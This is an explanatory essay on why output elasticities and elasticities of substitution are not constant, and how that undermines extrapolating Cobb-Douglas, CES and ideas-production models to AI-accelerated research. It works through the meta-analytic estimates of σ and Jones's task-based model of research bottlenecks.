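# Why local elasticities are not constant, and what that means for extrapolating growth models to AI

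## What an elasticity is and what growth models assume about it

An elasticity measures the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Economists use elasticities to describe how much more a factory makes when it buys machines, or how much faster a science advances when it gains researchers, and they build models of economic growth from them. In the last decade, some economists have used these models to ask how fast artificial intelligence (AI) research would go once machines did much of it, and how that would affect the wider economy. An elasticity describes the response to small changes around one point, but most growth models treat it as constant.

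### Output elasticity

The output elasticity of an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and every other input stays the same. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers produces 500 results a year and would produce 502 with 101 researchers and the same equipment. One percent more researchers yields 0.4 percent more results, so the output elasticity of researchers is 0.4. The elasticity has no units, so counting staff in dozens or results in hundreds would not change it.

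An elasticity is also the slope of the curve when output is plotted against input on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. For an output Y and an input X, it is ∂log Y/∂log X, or (∂Y/∂X)(X/Y). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and point out that a power function such as Y = X^a has the same elasticity at every point, equal to its exponent. Only power functions, with or without a constant multiplier, have this property, because only they plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes.

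If the laboratory's curve is a power function with exponent 0.4, every doubling of the staff raises output by 32 percent. If the building has a limited number of benches, later doublings raise output by less. Adding the 101st researcher could give the same result in both cases, so the experiment provides only a local estimate, valid near the staff sizes observed.

Few organisations will increase an input by one percent just to measure the effect on output, so economists often infer the elasticity from spending. A firm that minimises its costs divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of output. If the firm also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, then an input's share of total spending (its cost share, written s below) equals its output elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to work out how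 fast research effort grows inside AI companies, weighting the growth of staff and of computing power by what the companies spend on each. They note that if a firm does not optimise, its cost shares reflect only its own beliefs about what each input contributes. Even if a firm does optimise, its cost shares reflect today's prices and quantities, and don't show what share of spending would go to computing if the firm had a thousand times as much of it.

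### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a different quantity, although the similar name leads people to mix them up. It measures how easily one input replaces another at a given output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give an intuitive version: when the relative price of one input falls by one percent, a buyer who gets the most from a fixed budget raises its quantity relative to the other input by σ percent. The formal version replaces prices with marginal products, the extra output from one more unit of each input. With capital K, labour L and marginal products F_K and F_L,

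σ = d ln(K/L) / d ln(F_L/F_K).

Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because people buy them in the same ratio whatever their prices. Perfect substitutes have an infinite σ, and people buy whichever is cheaper.

When an input becomes cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Suppose computing power becomes one percent cheaper relative to researchers. If σ is 0.5, a laboratory buys 0.5 percent more computing per researcher, too little to offset the lower price, so computing's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2, it buys two percent more, and the share rises. Economists call inputs with σ below 1 gross complements and those with σ above 1 gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek use food as an example of a complement to other goods. As food became plentiful, people spent a smaller share of their income on it. Factory goods, which substitute well for handmade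 ones, took a larger share of people's spending as they became plentiful.

Because the cost share equals the output elasticity under the conditions above, σ also determines how the output elasticity, which is the slope of output against an input on logarithmic axes, changes as the mix of inputs changes. Let ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. With two inputs and constant returns, adding one percent more capital while holding labour fixed changes capital's output elasticity by (1 − s)ρ percent, where s is capital's cost share. If s is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, the elasticity falls by 0.7 percent for each percent of added capital.

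An output elasticity of 0.3 is compatible with any σ, so we can estimate the slope well while knowing little about the curvature. This seems to be the case for capital and labour. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. Correcting for publication bias, for data that lump industries together, and for estimates that leave out information on how firms choose their capital lowered the average to 0.3. *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (Nerlove, 1967) had already found that slight changes in the period or the concepts tended to produce drastically different values of σ.

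### Cobb-Douglas and CES

To get from an elasticity to a forecast, a modeller has to choose a functional form, the type of formula that links inputs to output. The simplest of the common choices is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^a L^(1−a).

In the Cobb–Douglas function, capital has the output elasticity a, labour has 1 − a, and σ equals 1, whatever the quantities. The name comes from a 1928 paper by Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas. *Rethinking Growth* (2025) recounts that exponents of 0.25 for capital and 0.75 for labour gave them a close fit to American growth between 1899 and 1922. With those exponents, ten percent more capital yields about 2.4 percent more output, and the hundredth such increase raises output by the same percentage as the first. Enough capital can therefore produce any level of output with any positive number of workers.

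The constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function is more flexible:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here σ is constant but can take any positive value, with Cobb-Douglas as the limiting case when σ approaches 1. The output elasticities can now vary with the amount of capital per unit of labour. Capital's output elasticity is aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]. The table shows its value as capital grows, with a at 0.25 and labour fixed at one unit.

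| Output elasticity of capital | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Cobb-Douglas, σ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CES, σ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

All three functions agree at the starting point, so an economist could not choose among them by measuring the elasticity there, however precisely.

When σ is below 1 and labour is fixed, output has a ceiling. The exponent ρ is then negative, so the term aK^ρ shrinks towards zero as capital grows, and output approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ) L. For σ = 0.5 and the numbers in the table, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.25/K + 0.75), which starts at 1 and never exceeds 1.33. Labour has become a bottleneck, an input that limits output however abundant the others are. As a multiple of starting output, the ceiling is (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where s is capital's initial cost share, so it depends heavily on σ. Gechert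 and colleagues report two averages for σ, 0.9 and 0.3. If s is a quarter, the ceiling is about 13 times starting output at the first and 1.13 times at the second. For gross substitutes there is no ceiling, and production can continue without labour. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review puts σ between capital and labour today at 1 or lower.

A CES production function allows σ to differ from 1 but still assumes that it is constant, which it need not be. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge in a footnote that σ might be high when labour is more abundant than capital and low otherwise, or the reverse, and that it might drift over time for unrelated reasons. They still consider a constant σ below 1 a useful starting point, given the estimates from many periods and settings.

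John Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution in 1932, and Joan Robinson independently derived an equivalent formula in 1933. The CES function entered general use through a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. Biddle (2020) says in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* that the paper had an immediate effect on research. Nerlove lists earlier uses of the function by Solow and by Trevor Swan in 1956, along with a separate derivation by Murray Brown and John de Cani.

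Both forms had data behind them, but they have stayed in use largely because they are convenient. They have few parameters, and models built on them often have short solutions. Economists are usually open about this. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which analyses taxes and inequality, gives "tractability" as its reason for using a Cobb-Douglas function. It adds that other forms would change its formulas for tax levels but not its qualitative results, provided they distinguished types of labour in a similar way. That defence is reasonable for questions about the direction of an effect, but much weaker for questions about how large something will become.

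### The ideas production function

Growth over the long run depends on technology as well as on capital and labour, and economists model the making of technology with another formula. An ideas production function turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and Ȧ (read "A-dot") is how much technology improves per unit of time. A constant multiplier, omitted here, sets the overall pace. Jones wrote the formula to describe the productivity of a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how others have since applied it to computing hardware, farming and medicine.

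The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort. At λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises the pace of discovery by only 41 percent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this loss by its customary name, the stepping-on-toes effect. It arises because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of discovery with respect to existing knowledge. If β is zero, one percent more knowledge brings one percent more discovery, and a research staff of fixed size can sustain a constant growth rate forever. A positive β represents fishing out, the tendency for easier ideas to be found first. If β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still increases discovery, but less than proportionally. If β is above 1, each advance makes the next one slower in absolute terms.

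Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if research effort, R, grows fast enough to offset the fishing-out term, A^(−β). Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, research effort has to grow 4% a year to keep technology growing at 2%.

Both exponents are output elasticities, and the formula holds them constant. It has the form of a Cobb-Douglas function whose exponents need not add up to one. Cunningham and colleagues start from the same relationship but do not assume that the elasticities are constant. Ord grants that a power of A is a natural and convenient choice for modelling AI that improves itself, but calls it "one very specific way of doing it".

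The data give little reason to prefer a constant exponent over other functional forms. Erdil and colleagues found that in many practical cases, no available measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort makes no difference. This result isn't taken to mean that research is useless, but if the records are too thin to show that λ is above zero, they can hardly show that it is the same at every scale.

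### Modest changes and very large ones

For most of the twentieth century, the choice of functional form mattered little in practice. Richard Nelson argued this about CES in 1965, and Nerlove reproduces his argument. Over short periods, replacing Cobb-Douglas with CES changes predicted growth by about ½ s(1−s)ρ times the square of the gap between the growth rates of capital and labour. Between 1947 and 1960, American capital grew about three percentage points a year faster than the labour force. With labour's share at two thirds, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces predicted annual growth by 0.01 percentage points. An error that small does no harm to an account of the postwar economy, but it also means that postwar data offered very little evidence about which form was right. Nerlove replied that σ could matter far more over long periods, or where capital greatly outgrew labour.

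AI is such a case. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would multiply it a thousandfold in under six years. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Once AI systems can do a researcher's work, adding chips amounts to adding researchers, so R can grow far faster than any human workforce has.

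Growth models of AI nonetheless use the standard forms mostly unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as a Cobb-Douglas combination of cognitive labour and physical inputs, inside an ideas production function with constant exponents. It suggests basing the exponent on cognitive labour on labour's share of income in the present economy. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine cognitive labour with research compute, the computing power a developer spends on experiments, in a CES function with a single σ. They then ask what follows when AI can fully replace human researchers. Both calculations assume that an elasticity from a world where people do nearly all the research will still hold after the supply of cognitive labour has multiplied by thousands, and no one has yet observed research under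 those conditions.

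## How a small difference in the curve becomes a large difference in the forecast

Consider a process with two inputs, one growing and one fixed. Set today's amount of each input, and today's output, to 1. Suppose that the process has constant returns to scale and that the growing input has an output elasticity of one third today. A CES function then gives

Y = [⅓x^ρ + ⅔]^(1/ρ),

where x is the growing input as a multiple of today's amount. Only σ, the elasticity of substitution, remains to be chosen. Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, calls such functions a family, because they share the same values at a baseline point and differ only in σ. The table shows output for three members of the family.

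| Growing input (x) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.031 | 1.032 | 1.033 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 10 | 126 |

The highest output is 8 percent above the lowest when the input doubles, but 84 times the lowest when the input rises a thousandfold.

An economist with ordinary data on output would struggle to tell the curves apart even after capital per worker had doubled. At the postwar US pace, that doubling takes 23 years, and over that period the difference between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 changes output growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Economists usually infer technical progress from the output growth that inputs don't explain, so someone who picked the wrong curve would probably just record slightly faster or slower progress.

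### Why the gap widens

The three curves have the same slope today, but the slope changes at different speeds. On logarithmic axes the slope is the output elasticity, which in this example also equals the cost share s:

s = ⅓x^ρ / (⅓x^ρ + ⅔).

For each unit of ln x (a 2.7-fold increase in the input), the numerator grows at the rate ρ and the denominator at the rate ρs. The elasticity therefore grows at the rate ρ(1−s), which is an absolute change of ρs(1−s) per unit. If s is one third, s(1−s) is 2/9, so the elasticity initially falls by 0.22 per unit when σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1) and rises by 0.11 when σ is 2 (ρ = ½).

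The logarithm of output is the slope added up along the way. If the slope went on changing at its initial rate, its average between today and x would be s + ½ρs(1−s) ln x, with s at today's value. Multiplying by the distance, ln x, gives

ln Y ≈ s ln x + ½ρs(1−s)(ln x)².

The first term is the Cobb-Douglas forecast. The second corrects for curvature and grows with the square of the log change in the input. For σ = 0.5, the correction lowers output by 0.1 percent when the input rises by a tenth and by about 5 percent when the input doubles. Since ln 1,000 is about ten times ln 2, the correction to log output is about a hundred times larger when the input rises a thousandfold than when it doubles.

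Nelson (1965), in *The CES production function and economic growth projections*, used the same correction. His postwar figure of 0.01 percentage points a year applies to one year's change, with the elasticity remeasured each year. A forecast of 1960 output made from 1947, with the elasticity fixed at its 1947 value, would have a larger error because the correction depends on the square of the change over all thirteen years. The error would be about 1.7 percent of output, or 0.13 percentage points a year, which is still small but thirteen times the one-year figure.

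When the input doubles, the formula works well. It gives 1.194 for σ = 0.5 and 1.294 for σ = 2, against exact values of 1.200 and 1.295. For a thousandfold increase with σ = 0.5, it gives 0.05, which means that adding more of one input would cut output to 5 percent of today's level. In the exact function, output never falls. The error arises because the elasticity in the formula declines at its initial rate forever, whereas the true rate, ρs(1−s), shrinks as s approaches zero. The approximate elasticity reaches zero when the input is 4.5 times today's amount and is negative beyond that, so by a twentyfold increase the approximate output has fallen back to today's level.

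For σ = 2, the formula fails later. At a thousandfold increase it gives 142, which looks tolerably close to the exact figure of 126. At a millionfold increase it gives about 4 million, while the exact figure is 112,000.

Adding cubic and higher terms does not fix the forecast, because the full series converges only up to about a 25-fold increase for σ = 0.5 and about a 620-fold increase for σ = 2. Beyond that limit, adding more terms eventually makes the answer worse. The limit comes from complex values of ln x at which the bracket in the CES formula equals zero.

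### The translog function

Economists also use this expansion as a production function in its own right, under the name translog. It is quadratic in the logarithms of the inputs. For the example here it takes the form

ln Y = s ln x + ½b(ln x)²,

where the economist estimates b from data instead of deriving it from σ. The translog has a good reputation for flexibility. Its inventors, as Jaumandreu (2026), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Firm-level Production Functions*, recounts, presented it in 1973 as a second-order approximation to any production frontier, and it allows σ to vary with the mix of inputs. But its output elasticity is a straight line in ln x. Unless b is exactly zero, that line eventually passes below zero or above one, so the translog fails at a distance in the same way as the formula above.

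In the 1960s Jan Kmenta derived the same quadratic form by expanding the CES function around σ = 1, which made σ easier to estimate. Nerlove reports Kmenta's finding that the terms this expansion leaves out cause no serious error unless the capital-labour ratio and σ are both very high or very low. That was reassuring for estimates of the industries of the time, but AI forecasts are mainly concerned with extreme capital-labour ratios, and it is uncertain whether σ will be extreme too.

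Jaumandreu raises another objection, which originated with Halbert White. A translog regression finds the quadratic that best fits the sample as a whole. The higher-order terms it omits are correlated with the ones it includes, so the fitted slope and curvature may not match the true ones at any particular point, even within the sample.

### Estimates from cost shares and prices

The simplest estimate of an output elasticity is a cost share. Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957, using revenue shares in place of the unknown elasticities of American production and assuming competitive markets and constant returns. Jaumandreu shows that cost minimisation alone is enough for a more general version, in which an input's output elasticity equals its share of variable cost multiplied by the elasticity of scale, the percentage change in output when every input rises by one percent. This version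 allows for market power and non-constant returns. The shares are still noisy for firms that are slow to hire or install equipment, because recorded prices leave out their adjustment costs.

A single cost share gives no information about curvature, but a change in the share does. In the three-curve example, doubling the input would bring the share to 0.20, 0.33 or 0.41, depending on the curve, and these differences are far easier to see than those in output. An economist who knows the share before and after a change can get a good estimate of the effect on output by using the average of the two as the elasticity. For σ = 0.5 and a doubling of the input, this gives an output multiple of 1.203, against the exact 1.200. A forecaster doesn't know the second share, and even with it, the average would give 3.2 instead of 1.5 for a thousandfold increase.

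For AI research, the first share is also hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how they split their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and list this split as one of the biggest unknowns.

To estimate σ itself, economists usually regress the ratio of inputs on their relative price. For a cost-minimising firm with a CES function,

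ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ−1) ln(E_K/E_L),

where w is the wage, r is the rental price of capital, and E_K and E_L are the efficiencies of capital and labour. Other versions use only the wage or only the price of capital. In principle they all recover the same σ. In practice they do not: Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, found an average of 1.1 among estimates based on the wage and 0.5 among those based on the rental price of capital.

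These regressions cover only input ratios that have occurred. In one country's data, the ratio of capital to labour drifts slowly over a few decades. Comparisons between countries span a wider range, but countries with high wages also tend to have different technology. Nerlove suggested that this pushes estimates of σ upwards.

### Substitution or technical change

The last term of the regression equation causes a deeper problem, because nobody observes the efficiencies E_K and E_L. Suppose capital per worker doubles over a generation while capital's cost share stays at one third. The United States after the Second World War looked roughly like this, and Miller notes that the steady shares initially led many economists to believe that σ was 1. The same history is equally consistent with σ = 0.5 or σ = 2, provided that workers became twice as efficient relative to machines. Effective labour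 then kept pace with capital, so capital did not become relatively abundant and its share did not change. Economists call technical change biased when it favours one input in this way.

The argument holds for any history of shares. Write the production function as

Y = [a(E_K K)^ρ + (1−a)(E_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Each year an economist observes output, both inputs and capital's share s. Pick any σ other than 1 and set

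E_K = (Y/K)(s/a)^(1/ρ) and E_L = (Y/L)((1−s)/(1−a))^(1/ρ).

With these efficiencies, the function reproduces that year's output and share exactly. Choosing efficiencies this way for every year in the record makes every value of σ fit perfectly, so only the implied history of technology differs.

In 1965, Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden circulated an impossibility theorem which, as Oberfield and Raval summarise it, shows that time series on output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify σ by themselves. The published version is Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare the difficulty to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities when either demand or supply might have shifted.

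The steady-share history fits both σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, but the two values give very different forecasts. If capital now rises a thousandfold while efficiencies and labour stay the same, output rises tenfold when σ is 1 but by only 50% when σ is 0.5.

To estimate σ, most studies assume that relative efficiency follows a linear trend over time and attribute the remaining movement in input ratios to prices. They typically find σ below 1. Grossman and Oberfield object that nobody can test the assumed trend without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb the effect of long-run price changes. The estimate would then measure how firms respond to temporary price changes, and that response is probably smaller than their response to lasting ones.

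Nerlove was more comfortable with such assumptions. He argued that the theorem did not undermine a well-known 1965 study of American growth, as long as efficiencies changed smoothly. He also worked out that an economist who makes the common mistake of assuming unbiased technical change will overestimate σ if σ is below 1, labour's efficiency grows faster than capital's, and wages rise relative to the price of capital. In the steady-share example, where the true σ is 0.5, that economist would estimate exactly 1.

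McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma challenge the pessimistic reading more directly in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*. They use simulated data to look for conditions under which an economist can recover both σ and the bias by estimating the production function and the firm's cost-minimising conditions together. They also normalise the function by anchoring it to a baseline point, as in the three-curve example. Their method seems to be an improvement, although Grossman and Oberfield count it among the approaches that still impose a path for relative efficiency.

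The alternative is to find price changes that are unrelated to technology. Grossman and Oberfield describe how Devesh Raval did this for American factories, using shifts in local labour supply caused by changes in how pleasant a place is to live, and the local effects of national changes in other industries. Neither should have much to do with a factory's own technology. Raval found values of σ between 0.3 and 0.5 for individual plants. This is stronger causal evidence than a time trend, but the factories faced only moderately different wages, so it cannot show what a factory would do if labour became a thousand times cheaper relative to its machines.

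Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman instead compared long-run changes in the price of investment goods across countries and found σ above 1, though they had to assume a particular form of technical change. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short used similar techniques but selected the data differently or adjusted for real interest rates, and found σ slightly below 1.

### What the collected estimates show

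Published estimates vary widely because researchers use so many methods. Of the estimates that Gechert and colleagues collected, three quarters lie between 0 and 1, 21 percent are above 1, and 4 percent are negative, which makes no economic sense. The distribution peaks near 0 and again just under 1. A modeller could find some published support for any value from 0 to 1.5.

Publication bias is also a large part of why the average is as high as 0.9. Researchers who get a negative σ know that something is wrong and try another specification, but they have no such warning when σ is too high by the same amount, so the high errors get published and the low ones don't. If this happens, imprecise estimates should be higher on average than precise ones, and they are. When Gechert and colleagues regressed the estimates on their standard errors, the predicted σ at a standard error of zero was about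 0.5. Several methods that allow for more complicated forms of selection gave 0.43 to 0.55. Positive estimates were six times as likely to be published as negative ones, according to one of these methods.

They also looked at estimates in a narrow band around the usual threshold of statistical significance, where 30 were just significant and 9 just missed. Some researchers may have favoured Cobb-Douglas too, since results just consistent with σ = 1 appeared more often than results that just ruled it out. That second comparison uses a dozen estimates at most, so it deserves less weight.

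The further reduction from 0.5 to 0.3 depends on judgements about data and method, which Gechert and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. Their 95 percent confidence interval reaches 0.6.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analysed 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies. They also reject Cobb-Douglas, but they put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They attribute most of the variation between estimates to how each study models technical change, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem, whereas Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change have little systematic effect.

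The next table puts these values into the three-curve example, with an initial elasticity of one third.

| Source of the value | σ | Output when the input doubles | Output when it rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.2 |
| Knoblach and colleagues, low end | 0.45 | 1.19 | 1.4 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias only | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
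| Knoblach and colleagues, high end | 0.87 | 1.25 | 5.0 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | 1.25 | 5.9 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.3 | 1.28 | 37 |

The evidence is reasonably strong that σ between capital and labour is below 1 today. But across the range of σ that Knoblach and colleagues consider plausible for one well-studied economy, the highest forecast for a thousandfold increase is still 3.6 times the lowest. These estimates are also for ordinary capital and labour, not for the inputs to AI research.

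The table also holds σ constant. Jaumandreu says economists have rarely discussed how it should vary, and suggests one natural case, in which an input becomes harder to substitute for another as it grows more abundant. For example, a firm can use extra labour to save on a material, but once it has made the obvious savings, further ones are harder to find. Suppose σ were 1 for the first tenfold increase in the input and 0.5 after that. After a thousandfold increase, output would be 3.2 instead of 10, and even perfect data from the first tenfold increase would not reveal the difference.

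## How much faster research goes as machines get smarter

Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning how much a little more of either adds to output. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that in an age of AI they should also talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Science has similar constraints. Experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is, because cells and animals take time to grow. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose among them.

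Expressed in percentages, the marginal return to intelligence is an output elasticity. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that shows what this elasticity equals and how it changes as machines improve. (Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones who introduced the ideas production function.)

### Research as a set of tasks

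Jones divides the research in a field into many tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, scientists identify a mutation, work out the structure of the protein it affects, look for a compound that disrupts the protein, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a researcher would.

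The model keeps the ideas production function, Ȧ = R^λ A^(1−β), and sets λ to 1, so doubling research effort R doubles the pace of progress. A can stand for any outcome that researchers want to improve, such as a factory's productivity or patients' survival. R is a CES average over all the tasks:

R = [average of r^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where r is the output of a task. The exponent ρ, which Jones writes as θ, is negative, so the tasks are gross complements.

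The effect of AI on R then depends on three quantities:

- γ is the share of tasks that machines perform.
- M is the average productivity of machines at those tasks, with extra weight on the tasks they do worst. Jones also calls it machine intelligence, though it measures research output and not test scores.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The lower it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the whole.

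At σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1), R is the harmonic average of the tasks' outputs. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) illustrated how much the less productive tasks hold down this average. If half the tasks have an output of one and the other half become infinitely productive, the average is only two.

### Why the elasticity equals the machine cost share

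Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and every machine becomes one percent more productive. The laboratory can now get the same machine work for about one percent less money, which frees a third of a percent of its budget. If it spends the savings on all tasks in the old proportions, it gets a third of a percent more of everything, and R rises by a third of a percent. For a small change like this, adjusting the proportions would add only a negligible gain, because the laboratory had already chosen the best mix. The elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence is therefore s, the machine cost share, which can never exceed 1.

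The cost share itself depends on the three quantities above:

s = γC^(σ−1) / [γC^(σ−1) + 1 − γ].

C, the cost advantage of machines, is how much more they produce per dollar than people would, averaged over the tasks the machines do. It rises in proportion to M. Since σ is below 1, the share falls as machines improve and their work becomes cheaper. Each one percent gain in M lowers the elasticity by (1 − σ)(1 − s) percent, or a third of a percent if σ is 0.5 and s is one third.

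Automating more tasks has the opposite effect. In many of Jones's examples, machines do half the tasks for a third of the budget, which at σ = 0.5 means they are four times as cost-effective as people. If machines of the same quality took over half the remaining human tasks, γ would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the elasticity from 0.33 to 0.6.

Jones takes one third as today's value because official American and OECD figures put labour's share of R&D spending at around two thirds. As Jones acknowledges, much of the remainder goes on buildings and materials. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* breaks down the $681 billion that American companies spent on domestic R&D in 2023. Pay, stock compensation and temporary staff made up 66 percent, close to Jones's figure for labour.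 Equipment, leases and depreciation made up only 7 percent, and that includes some buildings. The other 27 percent went on materials, contract research, licences and other costs. Some of those payments probably cover machines too, such as computing bought as a service, but one third looks like an upper limit on the machine share of business R&D.

### A thousandfold gain in intelligence

For a large gain, the elasticity changes along the way. If machine intelligence rises to x times today's level, the pace of research rises to

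[s x^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(−1/(1−σ))

times today's pace, where s is the initial machine share. The table shows the results for s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, next to those from an elasticity that stays at one third.

| Machine intelligence (x) | Research pace, elasticity constant | Research pace, σ = 0.5 | Elasticity afterwards, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
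| 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.016 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.25 | 0 |

A thousandfold gain in machine intelligence makes research 2.2 times as fast, compared with 10 times if the elasticity were constant. By then the elasticity has dropped to 0.016, so doubling machine intelligence again would add about one percent to the pace of research. Even infinitely capable machines would raise that pace to only 2.25 times today's level.

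The three-curve example in the previous section had the same initial share and the same σ but a ceiling of 1.5, because it fixed the quantity of the second input, whereas Jones fixes the research budget. Once machine work costs almost nothing, a laboratory can hire people with the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines. It then has 1.5 times as many researchers, each up to 1.5 times as productive as before, so the ceiling is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

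This works well for a single laboratory, which can hire at the going wage. Jones assumes fixed wages and prices throughout because R&D is only about 3 percent of the economy. The assumption is less convincing for a whole field that wants 50 percent more specialists within a few years. If the field could not recruit anyone, its ceiling would be 1.5. If higher wages attracted some recruits, the ceiling would be between 1.5 and 2.25.

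AI is also only one kind of research machine. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them while telescopes and centrifuges stay as they are, M rises only fourfold, and research speeds up by a factor of 1.44. If the machine share were 7 percent instead of a third, making every machine infinitely good would speed research up by 15 percent.

Even a factor of 1.44 would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones takes 1.8 percent a year as the historical growth rate of productivity and considers a rise to 2.6 percent, an increase of about that factor. Over 150 years, growth at 2.6 percent would multiply living standards by about 50, compared with about 15 at 1.8 percent.

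These multiples describe the initial jump in the pace of research, before any new discoveries are made. Whether the acceleration would last depends on β, the fishing-out exponent. If β is 1 and the research budget does not grow, a 2.2-fold acceleration wears off completely by the time technology has advanced 2.2-fold. Jones cites evidence that β is above zero both for the whole economy and for computer chips, so the long-run effect is probably smaller than the initial one.

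The ceiling is also sensitive to σ. With a machine share of one third, it is 1.8 if σ is 0.3, 3.4 if σ is two thirds, and 58 if σ is 0.9.

### Automating more of the tasks

The ceiling exists because people still do some of the tasks, so it rises when machines take over more of them. If people keep only a fraction h of the tasks they do now, the ceiling becomes [h(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ)). The next table again uses σ = 0.5 and assumes that machines initially do half of the tasks for a third of the budget.

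| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Pace with no gain in intelligence | Pace with a 1,000-fold gain | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 2.0 | 133 | 225 |

Automating 90 percent of human tasks with machines of today's quality would double the pace of research, as would making machines a hundred times smarter with no further automation. Doing both would speed up research far more than either alone, because automation removes bottlenecks and smarter machines can then do the automated tasks in almost no time. The larger multiples depend heavily on Jones's assumption that λ = 1, meaning no duplicated effort. With λ = 0.5, the limit would fall from 225 to 15.

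Jones uses these results to ask what would count as transformative AI, a term from Holden Karnofsky, who defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth roughly 10 to 20 times, Jones sets the threshold at a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. At σ = 0.5, no gain in intelligence can reach that threshold until AI has taken over 53 percent of today's human research tasks. Beyond that point the required gain falls quickly, to about a hundredfold with 60 percent of the tasks automated and about tenfold with 80 percent. With weaker bottlenecks, at σ = 2/3, the minimum share of tasks falls to 30 percent. For intelligence to cross the threshold with no further automation, σ would have to be above 0.82.

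Amodei is much more optimistic about biology, and expects that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more. The main evidence is that a few scientists make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

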